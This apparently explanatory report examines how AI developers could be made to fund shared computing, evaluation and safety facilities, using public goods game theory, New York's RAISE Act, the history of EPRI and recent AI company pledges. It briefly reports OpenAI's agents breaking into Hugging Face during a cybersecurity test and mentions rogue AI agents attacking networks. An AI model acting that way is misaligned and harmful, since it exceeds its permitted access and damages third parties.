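# Making AI developers pay for shared computing and safety infrastructure

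## What shared AI infrastructure is and who pays for it now

Shared AI infrastructure consists of computing clusters, evaluation capacity and safety facilities that serve organisations besides the one paying for them. For example, university researchers study models on public supercomputers. Government teams test new models for dangerous abilities, and other governments learn from the results. Emergency teams respond when an AI system gets out of control. Taxpayers and donors cover much of the cost today, while contributions from the companies that build the most capable models are mainly voluntary.

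AI developers have an obvious reason not to fund shared infrastructure. If a facility will exist anyway, or will help a rival as much as the firm that paid for it, each firm does better by benefiting from it and letting the others pay, which is called free-riding. Governments and industry bodies can counter this with pledges, matched subsidies, levies, minimum spending requirements or operating conditions. Older industries offer useful evidence of how such schemes turn out.

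The firms in question are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers and companies define the term differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed federal rules that would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

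### Three kinds of facility

How easily a firm can free-ride depends on whether the operator can turn non-payers away. Economists call a facility excludable when the operator can.

Computing clusters for outside researchers are the clearest example of shared AI infrastructure. Their users are mostly academics who want to train or study models but cannot afford the hardware. Britain has the AI Research Resource, built around Isambard-AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected to be among Europe's most powerful supercomputers for AI (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). In June 2025 the government funded a twentyfold expansion of the resource, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The National AI Research Resource serves a similar purpose in the United States.

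A cluster like Isambard-AI is excludable, because nobody can run a job on it without an account. An hour of processor time used by one team is also unavailable to others. The operator could charge for access, ration it or refuse it. This gives a funder limited leverage over frontier developers, because they own or rent far bigger machines and losing an account would barely affect them.

Evaluation capacity consists of staff who know how to test a frontier model, test environments in which the model can attempt something dangerous without doing harm, and secure access to the model, sometimes before release. Governments use the findings to make policy, developers use them to find faults, and customers can use them to check a developer's claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models for the British government. Its American counterpart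 is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Independent evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, also test developers' models or check their safety practices.

DSIT argued that the state should do this work mainly because developers tested their own models to no common standard, with results outsiders could not verify, and because tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. But the department gave the institute no regulatory powers or responsibility for release decisions, and it planned for information-sharing to be voluntary. A developer could therefore benefit from the institute's work without owing it anything.

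Evaluation is excludable in part. AISI can decline to test a particular model, but once it publishes its methods or findings every developer can read them. Test questions have a further awkward property, which Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out formally. In their model, the power of a test item to tell one strong system from another is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best current models. The function φ peaks when the two are equal, because an item that every system passes, or every system fails, does not distinguish between them. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked into training data or become something developers optimise for. Publishing an item pushes z towards 1 and its usefulness towards zero, so Esposito and Zhang would keep the live items protected, publish the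 procedures, and have public or quasi-public bodies keep paying for new items.

Safety infrastructure covers incident reporting, emergency response and open testing tools. Most of the people it serves never apply to use it. The British government set aside £40 million in its autumn 2026 Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The benefits of this kind of emergency response can't be limited to those who pay for it. If the unit stops an agent attacking hospital networks, it protects everyone who depends on those networks, as well as the reputation of a developer that paid nothing.

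Incident reporting falls in between. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the White House AI Action Plan calls for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center to pass threat intelligence to operators of critical infrastructure. The centre could send alerts only to paying members, but a member that fixes a flaw after an alert also protects its neighbours. Excluding non-members would save little money, since a warning costs about the same to write for ten readers as for a thousand. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York pass confidential safety reports to other states over a platform that financial regulators already use.

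### Private spending and public evaluation budgets

Just after their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Congress allocated $55 million for NIST's AI work, including $10 million for CAISI, according to an April letter in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its co-signatories asked for more. The four companies' planned spending amounts to $10 million roughly every seven minutes.

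Britain spends more, with DSIT budgeting £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October 2026. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, which the four companies spend in just under an hour.

The British government promised AISI the £120 million as new money in the same month, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The article doesn't give the number of years the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual £60 million. Even if the institute received all £120 million in one year, the combined total would equal about three hours of the companies' capital spending.

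Ratios like these are a poor guide to what a testing team needs. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that earn revenue for years, and some of it, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, has nothing to do with AI. Testing AI systems also shouldn't be expected to cost as much as building them. It is more useful to ask whether evaluators can afford to do their work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation used about $400,000 in tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for the use of a model. OpenAI paid for them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The bill was equivalent to about 4% of CAISI's annual allocation, which also has to cover salaries.

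A tight budget also weakens any rule that relies on the evaluator. OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that CAISI test every frontier model before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) found that under the proposal CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to test models on time. Khan also noted that OpenAI had not specified who would pay for compliance.

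The METR inquiry is typical of how developers contribute at present. OpenAI, the company under investigation, contributed voluntarily and in kind, which means providing computing time, staff or model access instead of money. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) describes a larger example, in which OpenAI and Anthropic will supply Britain's new biosecurity initiative with up to £200 million in model credits and access, alongside £165 million from the government. The £200 million is a maximum, and credits are valued at the price a customer would pay, which may be well above what the developer spends to honour them.

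### Five ways to make developers contribute

| Inducement | What it is | Who pays | Who controls the money | What happens to a firm that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A public promise to contribute that no law enforces | Firms that volunteer | The firm, until it hands the money over | Criticism, at most |
| Matched subsidy | Public money paid only if private participants put in a stated share of their own | The government and the firms that join | Usually a joint body, under the government's terms | It goes without the subsidy and often without access |
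| Levy | A compulsory payment by firms in an industry into a fund reserved for a stated purpose | Every firm the law covers | A public authority or an industry fund | Debt collection and penalties |
| Spending floor | A rule that a firm spend at least a fixed share of its revenue, research budget or compute on a stated purpose | Every firm the law covers | The firm itself | A fine, or an order to make up the shortfall |
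| Operating condition | A rule that a firm may operate or release a product only if it has access to a required safety service | Every firm that wants to operate | The provider of the service | It may not operate or release the product |

A levy and a spending floor are both compulsory, but they put different people in control of the money. Under a spending floor, a firm keeps control of its money and can relabel work it was going to do anyway. If the floor is badly drafted, its additionality (the spending that would not have happened without the scheme) could be close to zero. Pledges and matched subsidies can have the same problem.

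A levy or a spending floor also needs a contribution base, which is the quantity, such as revenue, compute or units sold, that determines how much each firm owes. Firms respond to the choice of base, and the base shrinks when activity moves to firms, products or places outside it. This is called base erosion. For example, a charge on training runs above 10^26 operations would miss any developer that learned to get the same capability from a smaller run.

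### Whether any law compels payment

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI developers to fund shared computing clusters, evaluation teams or emergency response. *United States*, Tam's survey from late November, reports that the US administration has favoured voluntary safeguards and that several bipartisan bills with mandatory ones have yet to pass. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds outside audits, but a developer that hires its own auditor is not contributing to a shared fund.

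New York comes closest. According to the New York State Senate's text of the Act, from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The state's Department of Financial Services will divide the cost of administering the Act among these developers pro rata. In the table's terms, this is a levy with an operating condition. California's law has no equivalent filing requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

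On a plain reading, the levy pays only for administering the Act. That includes a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, so developers will fund one small piece of shared safety infrastructure. New York has also opened an independent evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which will help the state's new AI office review developers' safety frameworks. The state announced the centre with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Act does not require developers to fund its operation.

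The Act also doesn't specify how to divide contributions among developers. "Pro rata" could mean by revenue, by compute or in equal shares, and each would produce quite different bills. A firm that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is little for a company with revenue above $500 million. If a firm doesn't pay its assessment, the office may charge a penalty equal to the amount owed. The serious sanction is the ban on operating, but no one has yet seen the state use it. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that the registration portal is already open, and developers must register by the day the Act takes effect.

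### When participation counts as durable

Getting a firm to pay once is easier than getting it to keep paying. Participation is durable if it meets four tests: firms keep contributing, their contributions hold up in real terms, they continue after the first subsidy, crisis or threat has passed, and the facility still serves its purpose.

A scheme has to keep its members. Retention is the simplest thing to count, but it can make a scheme look better than it is, because a company can remain a listed member for years while cutting what it pays.

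Contributions have to keep their value after inflation. Even government funding can lose value almost unnoticed, as AISI's budget shows. DSIT's plan cut the institute's funding by 9% in 2026/27 and then held it at £60 million a year in cash terms for three more years, so it would buy slightly less each year. The money promised in October may reverse this, depending on how many years it has to cover.

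Steady funding does not guarantee that the facility will keep doing its job. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing a useful test item rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write a question that is hard enough. This is an assumption of their model, though a plausible one. If it holds, an evaluation team with reliable funders and a budget that keeps up with inflation could still end up running tests that every model passes.

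Finally, the scheme has to outlast whatever prompted it. No AI scheme has existed long enough to judge this. The British government announced AISI's extra £120 million two days after governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as The Straits Times reported. Money is easy to find in a week like that, so budgets and model credits in a quiet year will be better evidence of whether support lasts.

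## Why developers underfund shared facilities and what changes their choice

Suppose five frontier developers can each pay 1 unit a year into a common facility, such as a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Each unit paid gives every developer a benefit worth 0.4 units, whether or not they paid. A payment of 1 unit therefore produces 2 units of benefit for the group, but the developer that paid gets only 0.4 back and loses 0.6.

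| Other developers paying | Payoff from paying | Payoff from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

In every row, a developer is better off by 0.6 if it doesn't pay. If all five developers refuse to pay, the facility gets nothing and each ends up with 0, although each would have netted 1.0 if all had paid. A developer does better by keeping its money even when it is certain the other four will pay, so distrust isn't the cause. Economists call this situation a public goods game.

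The result depends on how much of the benefit the payer keeps. A developer that gets back at least 1 for every unit it contributes will pay without any inducement. This may be why OpenAI paid METR to investigate OpenAI's agents, since the company had an obvious interest in learning what went wrong. If the return fell below 0.2, the five developers together would get back less than they paid. The facility would then be worth building only if people outside the industry also benefited, which is a good reason for taxpayers to bear some of the cost. Emergency response may well be such a case.

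### Matches, fines and exclusion

A government that adds m units for every unit a developer pays raises the developer's return to 0.4(1 + m). Paying makes sense once

0.4(1 + m) ≥ 1

so the match must be at least 1.5. At that rate the government covers 60% of the facility's cost. A one-for-one match would return only 0.8 and persuade nobody. The less of the benefit a developer keeps, the more generous the match has to be: if the return were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the government would have to put in 3 units for every private one.

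When the match ends, the return falls back to 0.4 and developers stop paying, unless the facility became so useful during the subsidised years that a developer's own return rose to 1.

Governments can also make their funding conditional on every developer joining. If the facility opens only when all five developers pay, each knows that refusing would keep the facility closed, so its choice is between a gain of at least 1.0 and nothing. But one developer that refuses can block the whole project, and a government that has already bought the building will be tempted to open it with only four paying.

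A fine has to cost a developer at least the 0.6 that it saves by withholding a unit. If the authority catches a fraction p of the units withheld and charges F for each, the condition is

p × F ≥ 0.6

A fine of 0.6 is enough if detection is certain, but the fine must be 6 if the authority catches only one case in ten. In the example, New York's penalty for an unpaid assessment would be a fine of 1, equal to the amount owed. That would deter withholding if the state penalised at least 60% of the units withheld, or 37.5% if it also collected the missing payments. With five well-known firms, the state would easily notice if one hadn't paid, but would find it much harder to detect a firm understating what it owed.

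A developer can reasonably support a fine that applies to itself. Under an effective law, all five developers pay and each nets 1.0, whereas without one each gets 0. So a company is not being hypocritical if it declines to contribute voluntarily while lobbying for a law that would force it to.

Exclusion works when access is worth more than the dues. If the other four developers are members, joining costs 1 and brings benefits worth 2.0. But a facility with only two members gives each of them 0.8, less than the 1 each paid. At least three have to join before membership is worthwhile, so someone may have to subsidise the facility at first.

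Exclusion can work even if some benefits leak out. Suppose a developer that refuses to join still gets a fraction s of what the other four members' payments would have given it. Refusing is then worth 1.6s and joining is worth 1.0, so the developer joins as long as s is below 0.625. For evaluation teams that publish some of their methods, s could be above or below that threshold, and for emergency response it is well above. An operating condition can work even when s is above the threshold, because a developer that refuses also loses the right to sell its product.

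### Repeated dealing

Developers that deal with one another every year can also punish a defector by withdrawing their own contributions. Suppose all five pay as long as everyone has paid so far, and all stop for good after one defection. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 unit next year. A developer that always pays gets 1.0 every year, worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. One that defects gets 1.6 this year and nothing afterwards. Paying is at least as good when

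1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.6, or δ ≥ 0.375

This is not demanding. Most firms care more than 37.5% as much about next year's profits as about this year's.

However, a developer also has to consider whether it will still need the facility next year. If its ordinary discount factor is 0.9 and each year it puts the probability of still needing the others' contributions a year later at q, its effective discount factor is 0.9q. It defects once q falls below about 42%. A company that expects to leave the market has a low q. So does a company that expects to win a race for dominance, because after winning it will no longer depend on what its rivals pay. If everyone knows which year will be the last, cooperation can unravel completely. Nobody pays in the last year, so a developer that defects the year before loses no future contributions, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

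Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If the others take two years to discover a defection, the defector collects 1.6 in both years, and the required discount factor rises to about 0.61. Mergers and exits make cooperation harder too. The required discount factor is 0.75 with three developers left, and with only two, both would be worse off paying than if neither paid.

The threat to stop paying forever may also be a bluff. After one developer defects, the other four can still net 0.6 each by continuing to pay, which would give the defector 1.6 every year. The threat is more believable when only three developers are paying, because if one left, the other two would lose 0.2 each by continuing. A scheme that relies on repeated dealing among patient firms could therefore easily settle at three payers and two free-riders.

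### When joint research raises spending

The example assumes that a developer doesn't mind its rivals benefiting. In practice a rival that learns something useful may take customers. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. Research lowers production costs, and some of the knowledge leaks to the other firm. The first firm's cost per unit is

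c₁ = A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost without research, x₁ is the firm's own research and x₂ is its rival's. The spillover β runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does.

D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared firms that choose their research separately with firms that choose it jointly to maximise their combined profit, while still competing for sales. Joint decisions raise research when the spillover, β, is above 0.5 and lower it when β is below 0.5. Knowledge leaked from one firm's research cuts its rival's costs, but the firm's own costs fall further, which makes it a tougher competitor. The net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above 0.5, the rival gains, and a firm deciding alone does too little research because it ignores that gain. When β is below 0.5, the rival loses, so firms deciding together agree to do less.

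If bγ = 2 in their formulas, where b is the slope of demand and γ the cost of research, joint decisions raise research by 78% at a spillover of 0.8 and cut it by 40% at a spillover of 0.2. In both cases the firms do less research than would be best for firms and customers combined.

In an erratum under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) suggested that spillovers are larger for generic, early-stage research than for work on a specific product, because firms find it harder to keep the results to themselves. By that reasoning, methods for testing or containing AI agents suit joint funding better than work on a company's next model does. But this is only an analogy, since their economic model concerns research that lowers production costs, and a better safety test may not do that for anyone.

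Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that firms that share their research results but set their research budgets separately make less technological progress and charge higher prices than firms that work independently. As in the public goods game, each firm spends less because its spending also helps its competitors. When firms share results and also set their budgets jointly, the combined gain to firms and consumers is the highest of the arrangements the paper compared if firms compete by choosing quantities, and in most cases if they compete on price. An agreement among AI developers to exchange safety findings could therefore reduce the amount of safety research unless it also commits them to a budget.

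Economists dispute how far to trust these models. *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) compares the two and finds that they conflict on key conclusions. It also questions the 1988 model for large spillovers, where that model favours cooperation. Once β exceeds about 0.41, the model gives research jointly increasing returns, meaning that two separate laboratories that leak findings to each other cut costs by more than a single laboratory with their combined budget would, which is hard to believe. The distinction between small and large spillovers is still useful, but the model does not justify treating 0.5 as a real threshold. Better evidence comes from industries such as semiconductors, where economists have measured how subsidised consortia affected their members' own research.

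### What people do in experiments

In laboratory experiments, people contribute more than the theory predicts, at least at first. For *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) recruited 112 students in Zurich to play a game much like the one with five developers. In each round, every member of a group of four received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each contributed token paid every member 0.4 tokens. Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds ("partners"), while the computer reshuffled the others after every round ("strangers").

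The students also played ten rounds of a version with punishment. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could assign them punishment points, and each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30. Selfish players would never pay to punish, so the standard prediction was that nobody would contribute in either version.

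| Group | Punishment available | Average contribution, all rounds (out of 20) | Average contribution, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Strangers | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Partners | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Partners | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time, and by the final round partners contributed 16% of their tokens and strangers less than 10%. Fehr and Gächter also cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which average contributions began at 40 to 60% and 73% of players gave nothing in the last round. With punishment, partners contributed 91% in the final round and strangers 62%.

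Punishment worked mainly because players aimed it at low contributors, who responded by giving more. In the partner groups, 89% of the players punished for giving less than everything gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. For the first three rounds, partners earned less in total with punishment than without it, but by the final round they earned about 20% more. When the experimenters removed the option to punish, contributions dropped at once, even in groups that had just cooperated for ten rounds.

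These students were in a very different position from AI companies. They earned about $32 each and could see exactly what everyone had contributed. In their working paper of the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) attributed the punishment to anger at free-riders, and a board that answers to shareholders may be less willing to pay to punish out of anger. The decline in contributions seems more likely to carry over to AI companies than the spontaneous punishment does, which is an argument for having a regulator do the punishing.

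A more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), added a race in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

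Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, although the two researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people play more safely. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choice either, but the opponent's last move did, in an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory. When the players were level and the participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by roughly 80 to 90%.

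The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made unsafe play less likely after both players had chosen safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). The experiment also had no common fund to pay into, and the risk fell on the player who took it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that developers would respond to the expected cost of a fine as closely as the formula p × F implies, and to expect them to copy a rival that stopped contributing.

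### Slowing down is a different choice

AI executives have said more about slowing down than about paying for shared facilities. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their progress so that safety work could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when profit-seeking firms would do this without a government requiring it.

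In the model, two firms each choose how fast to advance their technology, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk of disaster grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, pacing is the only stable strategy of the two: a leader that gets too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or pace, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

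Suppose, as a rough example, that racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year and that safety advances at half of the firms' top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety, they give up half of that growth. By the model's formulas, this is at least as profitable as racing only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to a constant rate of about 10% a year or more. The firms in this example count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower risk.

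Secrecy makes restraint harder because a cheating firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them. The longer it hides them, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a related case in which a firm that stops can never restart. In that case, racing until disaster strikes can become self-enforcing if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped. But when trust is moderate, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

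A company willing to slow down won't necessarily pay for shared facilities. In *Racing to Ruin*, when risk is high relative to the profit from going further, a firm wants to stop as long as its rival stops too, so credible information about the rival can be enough. In the contribution game, however, a developer that knows all four others have paid still gains 0.6 by not paying, so transparency alone doesn't solve the problem. Someone has to change the payoffs, or the developers have to care enough about future contributions to keep paying.

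Shared facilities could nevertheless make slowing down easier. Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress favours pacing, and better evaluation teams or more computing time for safety researchers might well speed up that progress. But in their model, safety advances on its own, and neither firm can spend money to accelerate it. If they could, both would benefit from whatever either one spent, so each would again have a reason to let the other pay.

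## Voluntary pledges made under pressure

No law enforces a pledge, so a firm that promises money to a shared facility needs some other reason to pay. It may fear that lawmakers will act if it refuses, want to protect its reputation, or hope to shape later rules. American electric utilities responded to a 1971 threat of legislation by founding the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). EPRI still exists, although its members cut their payments sharply when their industry changed in the 1990s.

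### The Electric Power Research Institute

American utilities did little research together in the 1960s. They set up a research council in 1965, but raising money one project at a time brought in far less than was needed. That November a blackout left New York City and much of the Northeast without power for 12 hours and led to congressional hearings. Even so, the council was spending only $7 million to $10 million on research when its planners drew up a much larger programme in 1971, according to EPRI (1993), the institute's twentieth-anniversary history.

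In the same year, two senators, Warren Magnuson and Ernest Hollings, introduced a bill to create a federal agency for electricity research, funded by a small tax on every kilowatt-hour sold. Utility executives asked for time, and the senators agreed to suspend the bill for one year. Shearon Harris, who ran Carolina Power & Light and led the utilities' trade association, promised to endorse the federal agency if the industry failed to set up its own programme. He then spent months visiting other chief executives, few of whom at first saw the value of joint research. Robert Bell of Consolidated Edison, who had helped to plan the industry's programme, later called the bill "the stick".

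The utilities incorporated EPRI in April 1972 with an initial commitment of $60 million. EPRI's first president, Chauncey Starr, recalled that before a Senate hearing the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader called the institute a sham to hold off the federal agency. Nader was largely right about the motive, but by the end of 1973 the institute had 100 staff and was managing more than 150 projects worth over $164 million.

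A similar threat could move the five developers in the earlier example, who each lose 0.6 on every unit they pay. Suppose they expect a law that would cost each of them K units, perhaps because the levy would be badly designed or officials would control the money. If one developer's refusal to pledge raises the probability of that law by Δ, paying a unit makes sense when

Δ × K ≥ 0.6

If K is 3, pledging is worthwhile only if refusing would make the law at least 20 percentage points more likely. Once lawmakers lose interest and Δ, that increase in likelihood, falls to 5 points, refusing has an expected cost of only 0.15 and the developer keeps its money. Developers can also free-ride, because pledges that stave off a law also protect the firms that refused to pledge. Magnuson and Hollings had a bill ready and a one-year deadline, and they were judging the industry as a whole, which gave Harris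 a strong argument to take to reluctant colleagues.

Utilities probably kept paying for the next twenty years because membership cost them very little. State regulators let them recover their dues from customers. Each utility also had a local monopoly, so it didn't lose customers by passing on the dues or by sharing research with other utilities. The threat of the tax doesn't explain the continued payments, since Congress had already accepted the industry's plan instead.

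Membership grew under these conditions. EPRI (1981) reported 650 sponsors with about 70% of the country's generating capacity, and a 1982 budget of $270 million. At its peak, the institute's membership covered about 90% of capacity, according to an appendix to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*, which draws on 1997 interviews with EPRI managers. Members paid dues set by a fixed formula based on their customers, generation and revenue, and got access to all the results.

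Deregulation changed both conditions. Congress opened the wholesale electricity market to more competition in 1992, and states began planning to let customers choose their supplier. A utility that paid for research now risked helping a competitor, and it could no longer count on passing the cost to customers.

Contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, a drop of 29% after inflation, according to testimony by Congress's auditors, GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998). Utilities made these cuts because they expected competition. Even in March 1998, customers in the states furthest along in introducing competition were only beginning to choose suppliers. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 12 left EPRI between 1994 and 1996, while most stayed and paid less.

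Utilities also moved their research money from joint, long-term work to private projects with quick returns. Some research managers, along with state and EPRI officials, suggested a compulsory charge on all electricity entering the grid, much like the tax the industry had prevented in 1971. Many of the managers told GAO that, although they generally disliked new charges, this would be fairer than a system in which some companies paid nothing.

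EPRI responded by letting members pay only for the projects they wanted and withholding the results from everyone else. By 1997 only about 10% of companies supported all or most of the programme, the National Academies reported. EPRI's managers recognised that members would neglect long-term and risky research, so the board reserved about 12% of the budget for it. The institute survived, but much of its research now served only the companies that had paid for it.

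Membership is broad again, covering about 90% of American electric utility revenue according to EnergyTech's company profile, *Electric Power Research Institute*. EPRI's total revenue was $503 million in 2024, according to tax filings published by ProPublica. Consumer prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2024, so that is about $250 million in 1995 dollars, less than members alone contributed in 1996, when the institute was already in decline.

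### Money and computing time from AI companies

AI companies have made several comparable promises since 2023, but few include a fixed sum, an end date and an outsider who can check delivery.

| Pledge | What the companies promised | Who can check | Delivery by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | More than $10 million, together with philanthropists | The companies' own forum and the grant recipients | Two rounds of grants |
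| OpenAI's alignment compute, 2023 | 20% of the compute it had secured | OpenAI | Team disbanded within a year |
| Alignment Project, 2026 | £5.6 million from OpenAI, plus support from Microsoft and others | The British government | First grants awarded |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | The full cost of new power supply for data centres | Utilities and their regulators, in part | Unclear, since companies had already begun |
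| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Employee-level access at Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators | Under way at Anthropic, partial at OpenAI |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Auditors chosen by each company | Evaluators announced by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Nvidia's British pledge, October 2026 | $250 million of computing over five years | The British government and researchers | Too early to judge |

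The AI Safety Fund is the most similar of these to EPRI, because rival companies pay into a shared fund for research that others can use. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety organisation, with help from several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the total as more than $10 million but does not give the companies' share. At $10 million, the whole fund would equal one year's allocation for CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

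The AI Safety Fund began making grants in April 2024. A second group of 11 recipients received more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund also paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that the non-profit SecureBio developed to test whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses. Developers that gave nothing to the fund can also benefit from research like this.

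The donors delivered grants but haven't committed to further funding. The forum has said only that it will spend the "remaining funds" on narrowly scoped projects, and it has announced no new contributions. Recipients can still confirm their grants, but the fund has lost some of its independence. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it until announcing its own closure in June 2025. The forum, which the main corporate donors founded, then took over and now decides what to fund.

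In 2023 OpenAI made a much bigger promise, to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to a new team working on how to keep highly capable AI under human control. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* reports that the team was gone in less than a year and both its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Leike's complaint doesn't prove that OpenAI missed the 20% figure. A team can run short even with a fifth of a company's machines, and the promise might have allowed OpenAI to supply most of the computing time later. To settle the question, an outsider would have to know how much compute OpenAI had secured and how much the team used. The contribution base also mattered. Haykel calls the promise 20% of OpenAI's "compute budget", which would grow with the company, whereas 20% of the compute already secured is fixed and would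 soon be small compared with new purchases. In either case, the team had to compete for machines with colleagues building products, and there was no outside recipient to complain on its behalf if the company fell behind.

OpenAI's contribution to Britain's Alignment Project is easier to check. AISI, the British government's testing institute, runs the project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 the government put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft and others, according to a press release reposted by Granted AI. AISI awarded the first grants the same day, but because the money is pooled, the grants don't show how much of its pledge each company has paid. The government knows what it has received, though, and would have good reason to chase a late payment.

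Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, promised Britain $250 million of computing resources in October 2026. The resources, worth $50 million a year for five years, are for testing the safety of AI agents, according to CNA. The yearly amount and named recipient make this one of the easier pledges to audit, although someone will have to decide how to value the computing time. In early December, the pledge was less than two months old.

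It may also be hard to tell whether the machines serve their stated purpose. CNA names robotics safety research at Imperial College among the beneficiaries, along with an Oxford-led programme called BOLD, which aims to help AI systems learn, adapt and work alongside people. Some of this work could easily be general AI research. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to donate, since researchers who build their tools on its chips may keep buying them. That makes the donation more likely to continue but gives Nvidia less reason to care whether the research is about safety.

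### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

AI companies came under much more pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing development if that became necessary. The statement did not ask any company for money, but it meant that executives had to protect their reputation with their own staff as well as with the public, and skilled staff can leave for a rival.

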